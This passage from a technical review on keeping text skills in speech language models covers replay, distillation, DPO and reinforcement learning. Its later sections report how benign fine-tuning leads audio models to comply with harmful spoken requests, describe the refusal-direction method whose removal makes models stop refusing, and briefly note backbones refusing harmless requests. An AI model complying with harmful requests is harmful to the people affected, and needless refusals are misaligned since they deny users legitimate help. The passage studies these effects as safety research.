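Cuervo and colleagues used a KL loss throughout SALAD's speech training, with the original backbone, given the transcript, as the teacher. In written tests, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 82.2%, slightly above its backbone's 81.3%. GLM-4-Voice, a 9-billion-parameter speech model, scored 13.6 points below its own backbone. Cuervo and colleagues attribute SALAD's result to distillation, but a third of its batches were ordinary text, and they report no run that separates the two effects. In their earlier experiments,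 the KL loss itself improved text performance only slightly, so much of the result may come from the replayed text.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) tested text replay alone in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*. Their model listens to speech and then continues it, writing each word before speaking it. For replay, a fifth of the batches contained web text, trained with next-token loss. For distillation, a frozen copy of the original Qwen3 backbone supplied KL targets for the words the model wrote. Replay alone made the model better at completing factual sentences, and distillation improved this further. Distillation also helped with written prompts, even though its KL loss applied only after spoken ones.

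The web text was a substitute for Qwen's training data, so next-token loss on substitute text is not always harmful. Using this loss on substitute text also worked for Hsiao and colleagues. This may be because speech training had damaged these models much more than Verilog had damaged Llama, so the benefit of training on ordinary text outweighed the harm of learning a different style. Chou and colleagues also started from a base model, which had no chat style to lose.

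### Training on the new model's own answers

Stored answers have a further weakness. A model learns from them to continue good text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the model in training write the answer and the teacher score every token. In Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, the score for written prompts is

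$$A(y_t) = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *π* is the text teacher. A token gets a low score when the speech model assigns it a higher probability than the teacher does. Maximising the average score over the speech model's own answers minimises the reverse divergence, from *p*_θ to *π*. This divergence is about 0.35 in the three-word example, mostly because the new model assigns too much probability to "No".

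Cao and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-Omni, using its text-only counterpart as the teacher and about 28,000 pairs of written and spoken prompts. On three benchmarks, the speech model scored on average 5.5% below the text model for written input and 11.3% below it for spoken input.

| Training | Shortfall on text | Shortfall on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 5.5% | 11.3% |
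| Next-token loss on the teacher's answers | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| Forward KL from the teacher | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| On-policy, text prompts only | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| On-policy, text and speech prompts | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The second row contradicts the result of Wang and colleagues, who improved a similar model with a text teacher's answers. Cao and colleagues ran the other methods in their comparison with X-OPD's hyperparameters, which may not have suited those methods. Still, their result suggests that answers from a text counterpart, which is not the same as an earlier version of the speech model, can harm a speech model that has already had its own instruction tuning.

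An earlier version of the model can also serve as the teacher. In *TS-OPD*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a speech model that was losing question-answering ability as it specialised in transcription. They used the model from before specialisation as the teacher for question answering and the specialised model as the teacher for transcription, which improved recognition while preserving question answering.

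*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) tested a way to train in several stages without storing every earlier model. A text model with 1.5 billion parameters learned five domains in turn, including safety and instruction following. At each stage, the previous version of the model served as the teacher on prompts from earlier domains. Without replay, the final average score was 6.2 points below that of a model trained on all domains together. Seven replay steps per earlier domain in each stage recovered 5.8 of those points. A speech developer could try the same approach, although the previous version cannot teach abilities it has already lost.

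### Faults and refusals that replay preserves

Replaying the backbone's own answers or probabilities preserves its mistakes along with its skills. If the backbone makes a false claim or refuses a harmless request, replay trains the speech model to do the same. A text model may also have learned to answer that it cannot hear audio, which would be false for a speech model.

DeSTA2.5-Audio shows that such habits can carry over. On unfamiliar audio tasks, it often answers that it does not have enough information. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to the backbone and consider it useful, because the model might otherwise invent an answer. But the habit would be a fault when the recording contains the answer.

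A model can also keep refusing harmful requests after speech training. On VoiceBench's harmful spoken requests, DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 98.3%, compared with 98.1% for a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama model. Its backbone was frozen, so this result shows that refusals can work with speech input but is little evidence about replay. Wang and colleagues changed their model's weights, and its refusal rate on written requests fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, a difference of about two requests.

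Jupiter-N started from Nemotron, a model with much weaker refusals. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, Nemotron's harmful completion rate was 78.6% without reasoning and 55.4% with it. Jupiter-N's rates were 73.4% and 53.8%. Replay does not add refusals that the original model lacked. Ordinary chat prompts rarely call for a refusal, so a developer who wants to preserve refusals through replay has to include harmful requests among the prompts.

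Developers can also remove bad answers before replaying the rest. Qiu describes a reinforcement learning method that applies its KL penalty only to answers that have passed a correctness check. After filtering, the remaining text no longer represents the full range of the original model's answers, so next-token training on it stops estimating the full KL objective. That is an advantage when the aim is to correct a fault. Jupiter-N's developer also needed answers that differed from the original model's. To change the name the model gave for itself, he had Nemotron answer questions about its identity under a system prompt describing Jupiter-N, then left the prompt out of the training examples.

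## Preference data and text-only reinforcement learning

Preference training teaches a chat model that one answer to a request is better than another. Replayed instruction examples show only a good answer. The next-token loss makes that answer more likely, but the examples do not identify the bad answers the model is likely to give. If speech training has made curt replies more likely, training on polite ones may make the curt ones only slightly less likely.

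Self-generated replay is a partial exception. A backbone's own answers and probabilities reflect any preference training it has already had, so a KL loss against that backbone can preserve the ranking it learned. Replaying another model's answers does not guarantee this. When Hsiao and colleagues replayed another model's answers, their chat backbone still lost much of its instruction following, although their experiment cannot show how much of that decline came from forgotten preference training.

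### One text pair in the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. *NaturalFlow* (2026), which applies DPO to speech translation, gives the standard loss. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l, it is

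$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*_θ is the model in training and *p*_ref is a frozen reference model, usually a copy made when preference training starts. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the reference.

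In an invented example, the written request is "Tell my boss politely that I'll be late." The preferred reply apologises and gives an arrival time. The rejected reply is "I'll be late." Suppose speech training on short answers has left the rejected reply about 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. The table shows this starting point and three possible results of further training, with *β* = 0.1 and natural logarithms. The next-token loss is summed over the preferred reply.

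| State of the model | Log-probability, polite reply | Log-probability, curt reply | Next-token loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of preference training | −15 | −14 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Both replies more likely | −13 | −12 | 13 | 0.69 |
| Polite more likely, curt less likely | −13 | −18 | 13 | 0.44 |
| Both less likely, curt much less | −17 | −22 | 17 | 0.44 |

In the third row, the polite reply has gained 2 and the curt reply has lost 4 relative to the reference, so the loss is

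$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[2-(-4)]\big) = -\log\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.44$$

The next-token loss is the same in the second and third rows, even though the model in the second row still prefers the curt reply. DPO gives those two rows different losses, but it gives the same loss in the third and fourth rows, and in the fourth the polite reply has become less likely than it was at the start. DPO trains the model to rank the good answer above the bad one but does not guarantee that the good answer stays probable, which is one reason to keep some next-token training alongside it.

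The choice of reference also matters when the model being trained has forgotten something. If the reference is a copy of the speech-trained model, the loss starts at 0.69 whether or not speech training has damaged the ranking. Suppose instead that the reference is the original chat model, which gave the two replies log-probabilities of −12 and −18. The loss would then start at 1.10 and fall to 0.69 only when the model being trained had recovered the original gap of 6.

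### Three designs for a speech model

A developer can mix text pairs into speech preference training to guard against side effects of the speech pairs. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to replace a written style with one that suits spoken conversation. The developers sampled several answers to each instruction and scored them on how well they suited conversation. They discarded an instruction if no answer reached 90, took the best answer as the preferred one, and kept a rejected answer only if 1.5 times its score was below the best score. They then converted the instructions to speech with a synthesiser. A model trained this way might also use the spoken style for written requests, where a user may want a table or a long explanation. Text pairs that prefer good written answers could counteract that.

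Developers of speech models often take preferences from text without using written prompts. *Slamming* (2025) describes training a speech model on 47,000 pairs built from a text collection in which each opening sentence has one sensible continuation and several implausible ones. Using more of a fixed amount of compute for DPO brought no further gain and sometimes made the model worse. *Voxtral* describes an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes two candidate answers and a text reward model ranks them, with a transcript replacing the audio in the conversation. Both ordinary and online DPO improved the answers, and online DPO improved them more. The reward model can judge content and style from the transcript, but not whether an answer suited the speaker's tone.

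JoyAI-Talker, which was trained on speech and text together, with DPO as the final stage, is closer to a true mixture. None of these projects includes a controlled comparison of speech preference training with and without text pairs, and no such comparison appears to exist for any speech model.

Preference training can also disrupt the output of models that produce speech. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), whose model answers in alternating text and audio tokens, found that DPO on all tokens put the text and audio out of step. The paper suggests that this may have damaged the model's ability to generate voice tokens, so it excludes those tokens from the loss. Text-only preference pairs contain no audio tokens, so the loss never includes them. Training on these pairs can still change the audio output indirectly, because text and audio share weights.

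A second design adds a text-only preference stage after speech SFT. This stage needs no recordings and can reuse the text model's rewards and prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a text-only reinforcement learning stage of this kind in a model for text, images and audio. The stage reuses data from two earlier text models and updates only the language model. The developers also froze the text tokens' input embeddings to limit drift between stages. Audex, which has the most detailed published results, follows the same design.

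The third design keeps a next-token loss on text throughout preference training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where *γ* sets the weight on the text. It would penalise the fourth row of the table, where the polite reply became less likely. The precedent is InstructGPT, a text model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its RLHF training lowered scores on some public language tests, and OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing updates from pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, cite that work as one of the sources of the term "alignment tax" for such losses. InstructGPT replayed general text to protect language skills. A speech developer would more likely replay chat examples, so the result is a precedent for the method and says little about how well it would protect chat quality.

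### Audex through reinforcement learning

Kong and colleagues began Audex's speech training from a checkpoint of its backbone that had finished SFT but had no reinforcement learning yet. They therefore did not have to preserve the results of preference training. They added speech first and then ran five text-only stages, which they describe as very similar to the backbone's. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, give the recipe for the backbone:

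1. Instruction-following training rewards answers that meet constraints a program can check, such as a limit of 200 words.
2. Multi-domain training mixes multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%).
3. On-policy distillation has earlier checkpoints score the model's own answers token by token, much as in X-OPD.
4. RLHF uses a large Qwen model to compare pairs of answers.
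5. Long-context training rewards correct answers to questions about long documents.

Most of these stages use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also ranks answers against each other. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 responses meet the constraints and earn a reward of 1, those four score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training then makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. The instruction-following stage filters out prompts for which all 16 responses succeed or all 16 fail, because those responses can't be ranked.

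The table gives Audex's scores after each stage. A dash marks a score that Kong and colleagues do not report.

| Stage | IFBench | ArenaHard | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: sound generation | 50.9 | 67.7 | 85.5 |
| SFT: all audio tasks | 52.4 | 59.4 | 86.3 |
| Instruction-following training | 78.0 | 52.2 | – |
| Multi-domain training | 78.5 | 48.8 | – |
| On-policy distillation | 80.2 | 75.7 | 85.6 |
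| RLHF | 77.7 | 81.7 | – |
| Long-context training (finished Audex) | 77.8 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The rise in IFBench from 52.4 to 78.0 is the clearest sign that imitation had not fully taught the model to follow instructions. During SFT, Audex made more than one pass through text drawn from a collection with about 790,000 instruction-following examples, by Yang and colleagues' count, but still did not score near 78.

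Knowledge scores reflected almost none of the change in chat quality. MMLU-Redux rose slightly between the two SFT stages even though ArenaHard fell. Over the whole sequence, the published MMLU-Redux scores vary by no more than 0.9 points, while ArenaHard scores vary by 33. A developer who monitored only MMLU-Redux could not distinguish the model with the worst chat answers from the finished one.

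The low point on ArenaHard came during reinforcement learning, after speech training had ended. Pyatkin and colleagues saw the same conflict in a text model, where training on checkable constraints lowered a chat score. Yang and colleagues put instruction-following training before RLHF because instruction-following training can harm chat quality, whereas RLHF, in their experience, barely affects instruction following. In Audex the effect was a little larger. IFBench fell from 80.2 to 77.7 during RLHF, a drop of about seven prompts on a test with only 294.

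Distillation, the third stage, accounts for most of the recovery, raising ArenaHard by 27 points, compared with six for RLHF. Kong and colleagues do not specify the teachers for Audex. In the backbone's recipe, one of the three teachers was a checkpoint that had already gone through RLHF, so distillation transferred what that checkpoint had learned from preferences. After 52 steps of distillation, the backbone scored 85.5 on ArenaHard's hard prompts and 71.0 on creative writing, while RLHF from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2.

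### What speech training had removed

The right baseline for Audex's ArenaHard score of 59.4 after SFT is the SFT checkpoint from which Audex started. The finished backbone scored 83.5, but it had gone through reinforcement learning and Audex at that point had not, so the 24-point gap does not isolate the effect of speech training.

Some of that checkpoint's scores are available indirectly, because Audex's warm-up left the text weights unchanged. Compared with them, Audex's later scores show small losses at most:

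| Test | Backbone's SFT checkpoint | After sound generation | After all audio tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.9 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.8 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 91.7 |

AIME has 30 problems, so the final difference of 1.5 points is less than half a problem on average. Neither report identifies an ArenaHard or IFBench score as the SFT checkpoint's, so there is no baseline for chat or instruction following. The second audio stage lowered chat quality, but the total effect of speech training on it is unknown.

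Yang and colleagues report that after the first round of reinforcement learning, which trained instruction following, the backbone scored 83.1 on IFBench and Audex scored 78.0. The finished models scored 82.9 and 77.8, so the later stages did not close the five-point gap. Speech training may have lowered Audex's score before this round, or made the model less responsive to this kind of reward.

The gap did narrow on ArenaHard. The backbone's two scores before distillation average 56.1, about seven points above Audex at what seems to be the same stage. The difference was about 2.5 points after distillation and 1.9 between the finished models. Text preference training therefore seems to have closed most of the gap in chat, but not the gap in following precise constraints. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there was only one run of each model.

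The finished backbone also went through two training stages that Audex skipped, for competitive programming and software engineering. These stages may explain why the backbone scored about two points higher than Audex on coding tests, so speech training did not necessarily cause the gap.

### What the text stages did to speech

None of the five stages contained audio, so they could have made Audex forget audio skills rather than text skills. The next table gives Audex's speech and sound scores from the end of SFT onward. The clean and noisy columns give word error rates on LibriSpeech, with background sound added at seven levels to the noisy recordings. BigBench Audio tests reasoning on spoken questions. The AudioCaps column gives the distance between the audio features of generated sounds, as a group, and those of real recordings. Lower is better in every column except BigBench Audio.

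| Stage | Clean WER | Noisy WER | BigBench Audio | AudioCaps distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of SFT | 1.33 | 2.75 | 88.0 | 60.9 |
| Instruction-following training | 1.34 | 2.77 | 88.9 | 65.3 |
| Multi-domain training | 1.36 | 2.73 | 90.9 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.32 | 3.32 | 90.0 | 64.2 |
| RLHF | 1.36 | 3.03 | 89.7 | 64.3 |
| Long-context training | 1.34 | 2.92 | 90.0 | 66.9 |

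Transcription of clean speech did not change meaningfully. Errors on noisy speech rose by about a fifth during distillation, then fell back to 6% above their starting level, a change that tests on clean recordings alone would not have shown. Sound generation worsened the most. Its distance was 10% larger at the end than at the start, with most of the increase in the first text stage. On SongDescriber, a similar test for music, the distance rose from 58.1 to 62.7. Kong and colleagues call these changes negligible for this measure, and even the worse figures compare well with those of other systems. But both distances rose, which suggests a small, real loss of quality.

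The improvement on BigBench Audio probably comes from better reasoning in text. For this test, Audex transcribes the question, works out an answer in writing and then reads it aloud, so the middle step benefits directly from text training.

A model can improve on questions about sounds without listening better, so gains on these questions need careful interpretation. After reinforcement learning on audio questions in *Omni-R1* (2025), Qwen2-Audio's score without the recordings rose from 30.5% to 44.6%. Training on text-only questions also raised scores on audio questions, though training with audio worked better. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) likewise attributes most post-training gains in audio models to the text of the questions. Audex's scores on such tests barely changed. Its score on MMAR, a test of reasoning about speech, sound and music, went from 62.7 to 63.2, so there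 is little gain to attribute to either better listening or better use of the text.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning may have preserved Audex's speech skills because it changes a model less than SFT does. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared the two methods on text models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on others, including mathematics and two safety tests. They used answers from a larger Llama model for SFT and GRPO for reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

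| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

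They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current model. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal model, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence. To see why this could matter, they simulated a model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Forward KL stretched the new hump, then moved probability away from the old one to cover the target. By the time the curve covered 90% of the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.12. Reverse KL shifted the new hump into place and left the old one largely intact. With only one hump, however, forward KL forgot slightly less than reverse KL (0.64 against 0.70). The explanation therefore assumes that a language model already has separate regions for different skills.

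Experiments on the real models ruled out two other explanations. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but removing the penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler method without GRPO's way of scoring answers, learned less but also caused little forgetting.

SFT on new answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting, so the data did not have to be perfectly fresh. SFT on correct answers that the initial model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting. This doesn't contradict the success of self-generated replay, because the stored answers here were for the new task rather than for old tasks.

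Researchers disagree about the mechanism. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the original model, and that on-policy training finds solutions close to the original. Chen and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the attention heads of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. In that study, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

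All three studies used language models without speech, though Shenfeld and colleagues also tested robotics models. Audex's results are consistent with their findings but do not test them, because Kong and colleagues did not run a comparable SFT stage on text after speech training. The speech scores may also have stayed stable simply because the training was too short, and its learning rate too low, to do much damage with any method. The backbone's versions of the five stages took only about 360 updates in total, at a learning rate of around 3 × 10⁻⁶, while the peak rate in Audex's main SFT stages was 2 × 10⁻⁵.

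On-policy training also cannot easily replace SFT when a backbone first learns speech. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of sampled answers, and a model that cannot yet understand audio will rarely produce a usable transcript to reward. The first speech stages therefore still depend on SFT. Forgetting is worst in these stages, so text replay can help most there.

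## What speech fine-tuning does to refusals

Training a speech model on harmless questions can make it more likely to answer harmful ones. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested this on three models that already handled speech: Kimi-Audio, NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Each has a backbone of about 7 billion parameters.

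The training data came from SD-QA, a set of 6,083 factual questions read aloud by native speakers from 11 English accent regions. One question is what language people speak in Monaco, and the answer is "French". Roh and colleagues trained each model on a random quarter, half or three quarters of the set, using LoRA on the backbone and keeping the audio encoder frozen. They then played the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful.

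| Model | Test | Before | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AdvBench | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SafetyBench | 11.71 | 19.60 | 21.83 | 24.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SafetyBench | 3.41 | 19.28 | 22.36 | 21.94 |
| Kimi-Audio | AdvBench | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Kimi-Audio | SafetyBench | 14.16 | 12.78 | 12.46 | 25.45 |

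Audio Flamingo 3's harmful answers on AdvBench rose steadily with more data, from 40 to 128. Qwen2.5-Omni gave one harmful answer before training and between 27 and 64 afterwards. It took little training to cause this. A quarter of SD-QA is about 1,500 questions, and Audio Flamingo 3 trained on them three times in about 570 updates.

Kimi-Audio's results both rose and fell. With one result per condition, its jump at 75% could have come from the extra data or from chance. Its learning rate was also ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3, so the table does not show which model is more fragile. Other ways of selecting the harmless data caused anything from almost no change to far more damage than random sampling.

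As with forgotten chat skills, the likely cause is that the training data doesn't exercise the ability to refuse, since none of its questions calls for it.

Measured general ability changed much less. Roh and colleagues gave a spoken version of BBH to three checkpoints with badly weakened refusals. Qwen2.5-Omni went from 59.5% to 60.2%, Audio Flamingo 3 from 52.5% to 48.5% and Kimi-Audio from 63.7% to 58.4%. But each of the four BBH tasks they used has only two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 scored close to that both before and after fine-tuning, so its result is weak evidence of how much ability it kept. Qwen2.5-Omni is the clearest case of a model that lost refusals but kept its reasoning ability.

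### Training on the same questions as text

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the questions, with the same LoRA settings and number of steps, but still tested them with spoken harmful requests. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. This comparison used a selected part of SD-QA instead of a random one, so its rates can't be compared with those above. The table gives harmful-response rates on AdvBench after training on a quarter of the questions.

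| Model | Before | Trained on audio | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Audio training weakened refusals in Audio Flamingo 3, but text training did not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both weakened refusals, and text training weakened them more on average across the amounts of data.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how audio reaches the backbone. They believe Audio Flamingo 3's two-layer adapter places speech far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse, so text training would largely leave the model's handling of speech unchanged. They describe Qwen2.5-Omni as passing its encoder's output straight to the backbone, so that text and speech overlap and training on either disturbs the same refusals.

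*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) gives some support to the second half of this account. Foo and Lee used written prompts to link an internal signal in Qwen2.5-Omni to refusal, then found that it also affected how strongly the model leaned towards refusing spoken prompts. They did not run that test on Audio Flamingo 3. The two models also differed in learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵ for Audio Flamingo 3 and 10⁻⁴ for Qwen2.5-Omni) and training history, and two models are too few to separate these explanations.

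Text-only data does not always protect refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless text transcripts damaged Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken refusals more than fine-tuning on the recordings did. This experiment did not test replay, because the models were trained on text alone and the answers came from a dataset. Self-generated replay or a KL loss might have protected refusals better.

Public instruction data raises the same concern. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes fine-tuning text models on harmless examples from collections such as Alpaca, which also supplied some of VoiceTextBlender's instructions. One model complied with none of the harmful test requests before this fine-tuning and with 83% of them afterward. Avoiding the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety reduced the compliance rate to 54%. A developer who replays such text to protect chat quality could therefore weaken refusals,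 unless the mixture also contains safety examples.

### The refusal direction

To find out what had changed inside the models, Roh and colleagues measured a refusal direction, using a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Arditi and colleagues averaged the hidden states separately for harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. Removing this direction from a text model's hidden states made the model stop refusing, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests.

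Roh and colleagues used only harmful requests and compared those that the original model had refused, *R*, with those it had complied with, *C*. If **h** is the hidden state at the last input token in layer *ℓ*, the direction **r** and the projection *p* of a request *x* are

$$\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbf{h}_x^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{h}_x^{(\ell)}, \qquad p^{(\ell)}(x) = \mathbf{h}_x^{(\ell)}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

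As an invented example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. If refused requests average (9, 2) and requests the model complied with average (3, 2), the difference is (6, 0), which has a length of 6. Dividing by that length gives the direction (1, 0), so a hidden state's projection onto it is its first number. A new request with the hidden state (8, 5) has a projection of 8, close to the refused average of 9. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, since the requests the model complied with average 3.

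In both original models, the projection rose sharply in layers 20 to 26 of the backbone's 28, numbered from 0. Roh and colleagues then kept the direction fixed and measured the fine-tuned models against it. These figures are for layer 26, again with the selected questions:

| Model and training | Average projection | Harmful responses on AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.69 |
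| Audio Flamingo 3, audio, 25% of the data | 34 | 20.19 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, audio, 75% of the data | 8 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio, 25% of the data | 37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, text, 25% of the data | 42 | 16.35 |

After text training on a quarter of the data, Audio Flamingo 3's projection stayed near its original level, which is consistent with its behaviour. The projection matches Qwen2.5-Omni's behaviour less well. It fell by 88% after audio training, yet fewer than 10% of the model's answers were harmful. The text-trained version had a slightly higher projection than the audio-trained one and gave harmful answers more often, although Roh and colleagues describe text training as suppressing the signal more deeply.

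The way they built the direction may explain this. Qwen2.5-Omni complied with only one of the 520 requests, so its direction is the difference between the average of 519 hidden states and a single hidden state. Anything unusual about that one request, such as its topic or length, became part of the "refusal" direction. Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 40, which is better but still few. The group sizes also match the harmful-response rates exactly, so the refused group apparently includes every answer that the classifier did not judge harmful, even irrelevant ones.

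A fixed direction can also mislead if fine-tuning moves the refusal mechanism instead of switching it off. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports such a shift in a Llama model fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that text models have distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, along with a shared core. A model could therefore keep much of its ability to refuse despite a drop along one old direction.

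### Whether the models still recognise harm

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. Restoring refusals should therefore be easier than teaching a model again which requests are harmful.

One of their arguments is that the audio encoder was frozen, so the features it sends to the backbone did not change. This shows only that the models received the same sound information. Recognizing a harmful request requires understanding its meaning, and much of that happens in the backbone, which LoRA did change. Foo and Lee found that refusal of spoken requests depends mainly on the backbone's middle and later layers.

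The models' response to a safety instruction is better evidence. When Roh and colleagues told the fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, harmful answers almost disappeared. This suggests the models could still tell which requests were harmful, unless the instruction made them refuse nearly everything.

Experiments on text models also make the conclusion plausible. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, and the harmfulness signal largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) found that a Llama model became more likely to comply after harmless fine-tuning, even though its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separate.

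The text models that Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues studied could still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning, but lost the ability to refuse them. These two results also undermine Roh and colleagues' claims that this pattern is specific to audio models and that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both abilities.

Even clearly separate representations don't prove that a model uses the distinction. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless spoken requests almost perfectly at an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing that information from the layer barely affected refusals. A more direct test is to ask the model whether a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues did this for written requests by appending "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and the same question would work on a speech model before and after fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues inferred that models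 recognized harmful requests but didn't run this test.

### Three ways to limit the damage

The most effective remedy that Roh and colleagues tested was a safety instruction, a short written system prompt that told the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests and explain why. They added it to three checkpoints with badly weakened refusals. The rate of harmful responses on AdvBench fell to zero for Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, it fell to 0.43% for Kimi-Audio, 5.86% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 5.92% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was still higher than the 3.41% it scored before fine-tuning, without any such prompt.

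The prompt requires no retraining, but it helps only while it is in place. Its side effects are unclear because the published results do not show how often the prompted models refused harmless requests.

Selecting harmless training questions that are as far as possible from harmful content, as measured by embeddings, can reduce the damage to refusals, but not dependably. Audio Flamingo 3's harmful-response rate fell below its original level on both tests at every amount of data. Kimi-Audio's results were mixed, with AdvBench rates from 0.19% to 21.54%. Qwen2.5-Omni's AdvBench rate still rose, to between 1.73% and 10.77%.

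Training on reasoning data caused smaller safety losses. Roh and colleagues took the two models that had already learned to reason in writing and trained them on a dataset whose answers include written reasoning. Audio Flamingo 3 stayed between 7.69% and 8.27% on AdvBench and improved on SafetyBench. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed at or below 1.15% on AdvBench. They suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a harmful request and correct its response, and they show an example of this from Qwen2.5-Omni.

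Their other results make it doubtful that reasoning was the cause. The same two models also changed little on AdvBench after training on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers and no written reasoning. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 6.54% and 7.31% in two such runs, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 1.15% and 1.54%. Some other feature of the data may have mattered more. Training on the same questions with and without written reasoning would show whether reasoning was the cause.

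### Written and spoken requests

All of the harmful requests in these experiments were spoken, so the results do not show whether the models also became more willing to answer harmful requests in writing. If a model refuses a written request but answers the same request when it is spoken, its refusals have survived but have not carried over to speech. If it answers both, speech training may have damaged the refusals themselves, and text replay can address that kind of loss directly.

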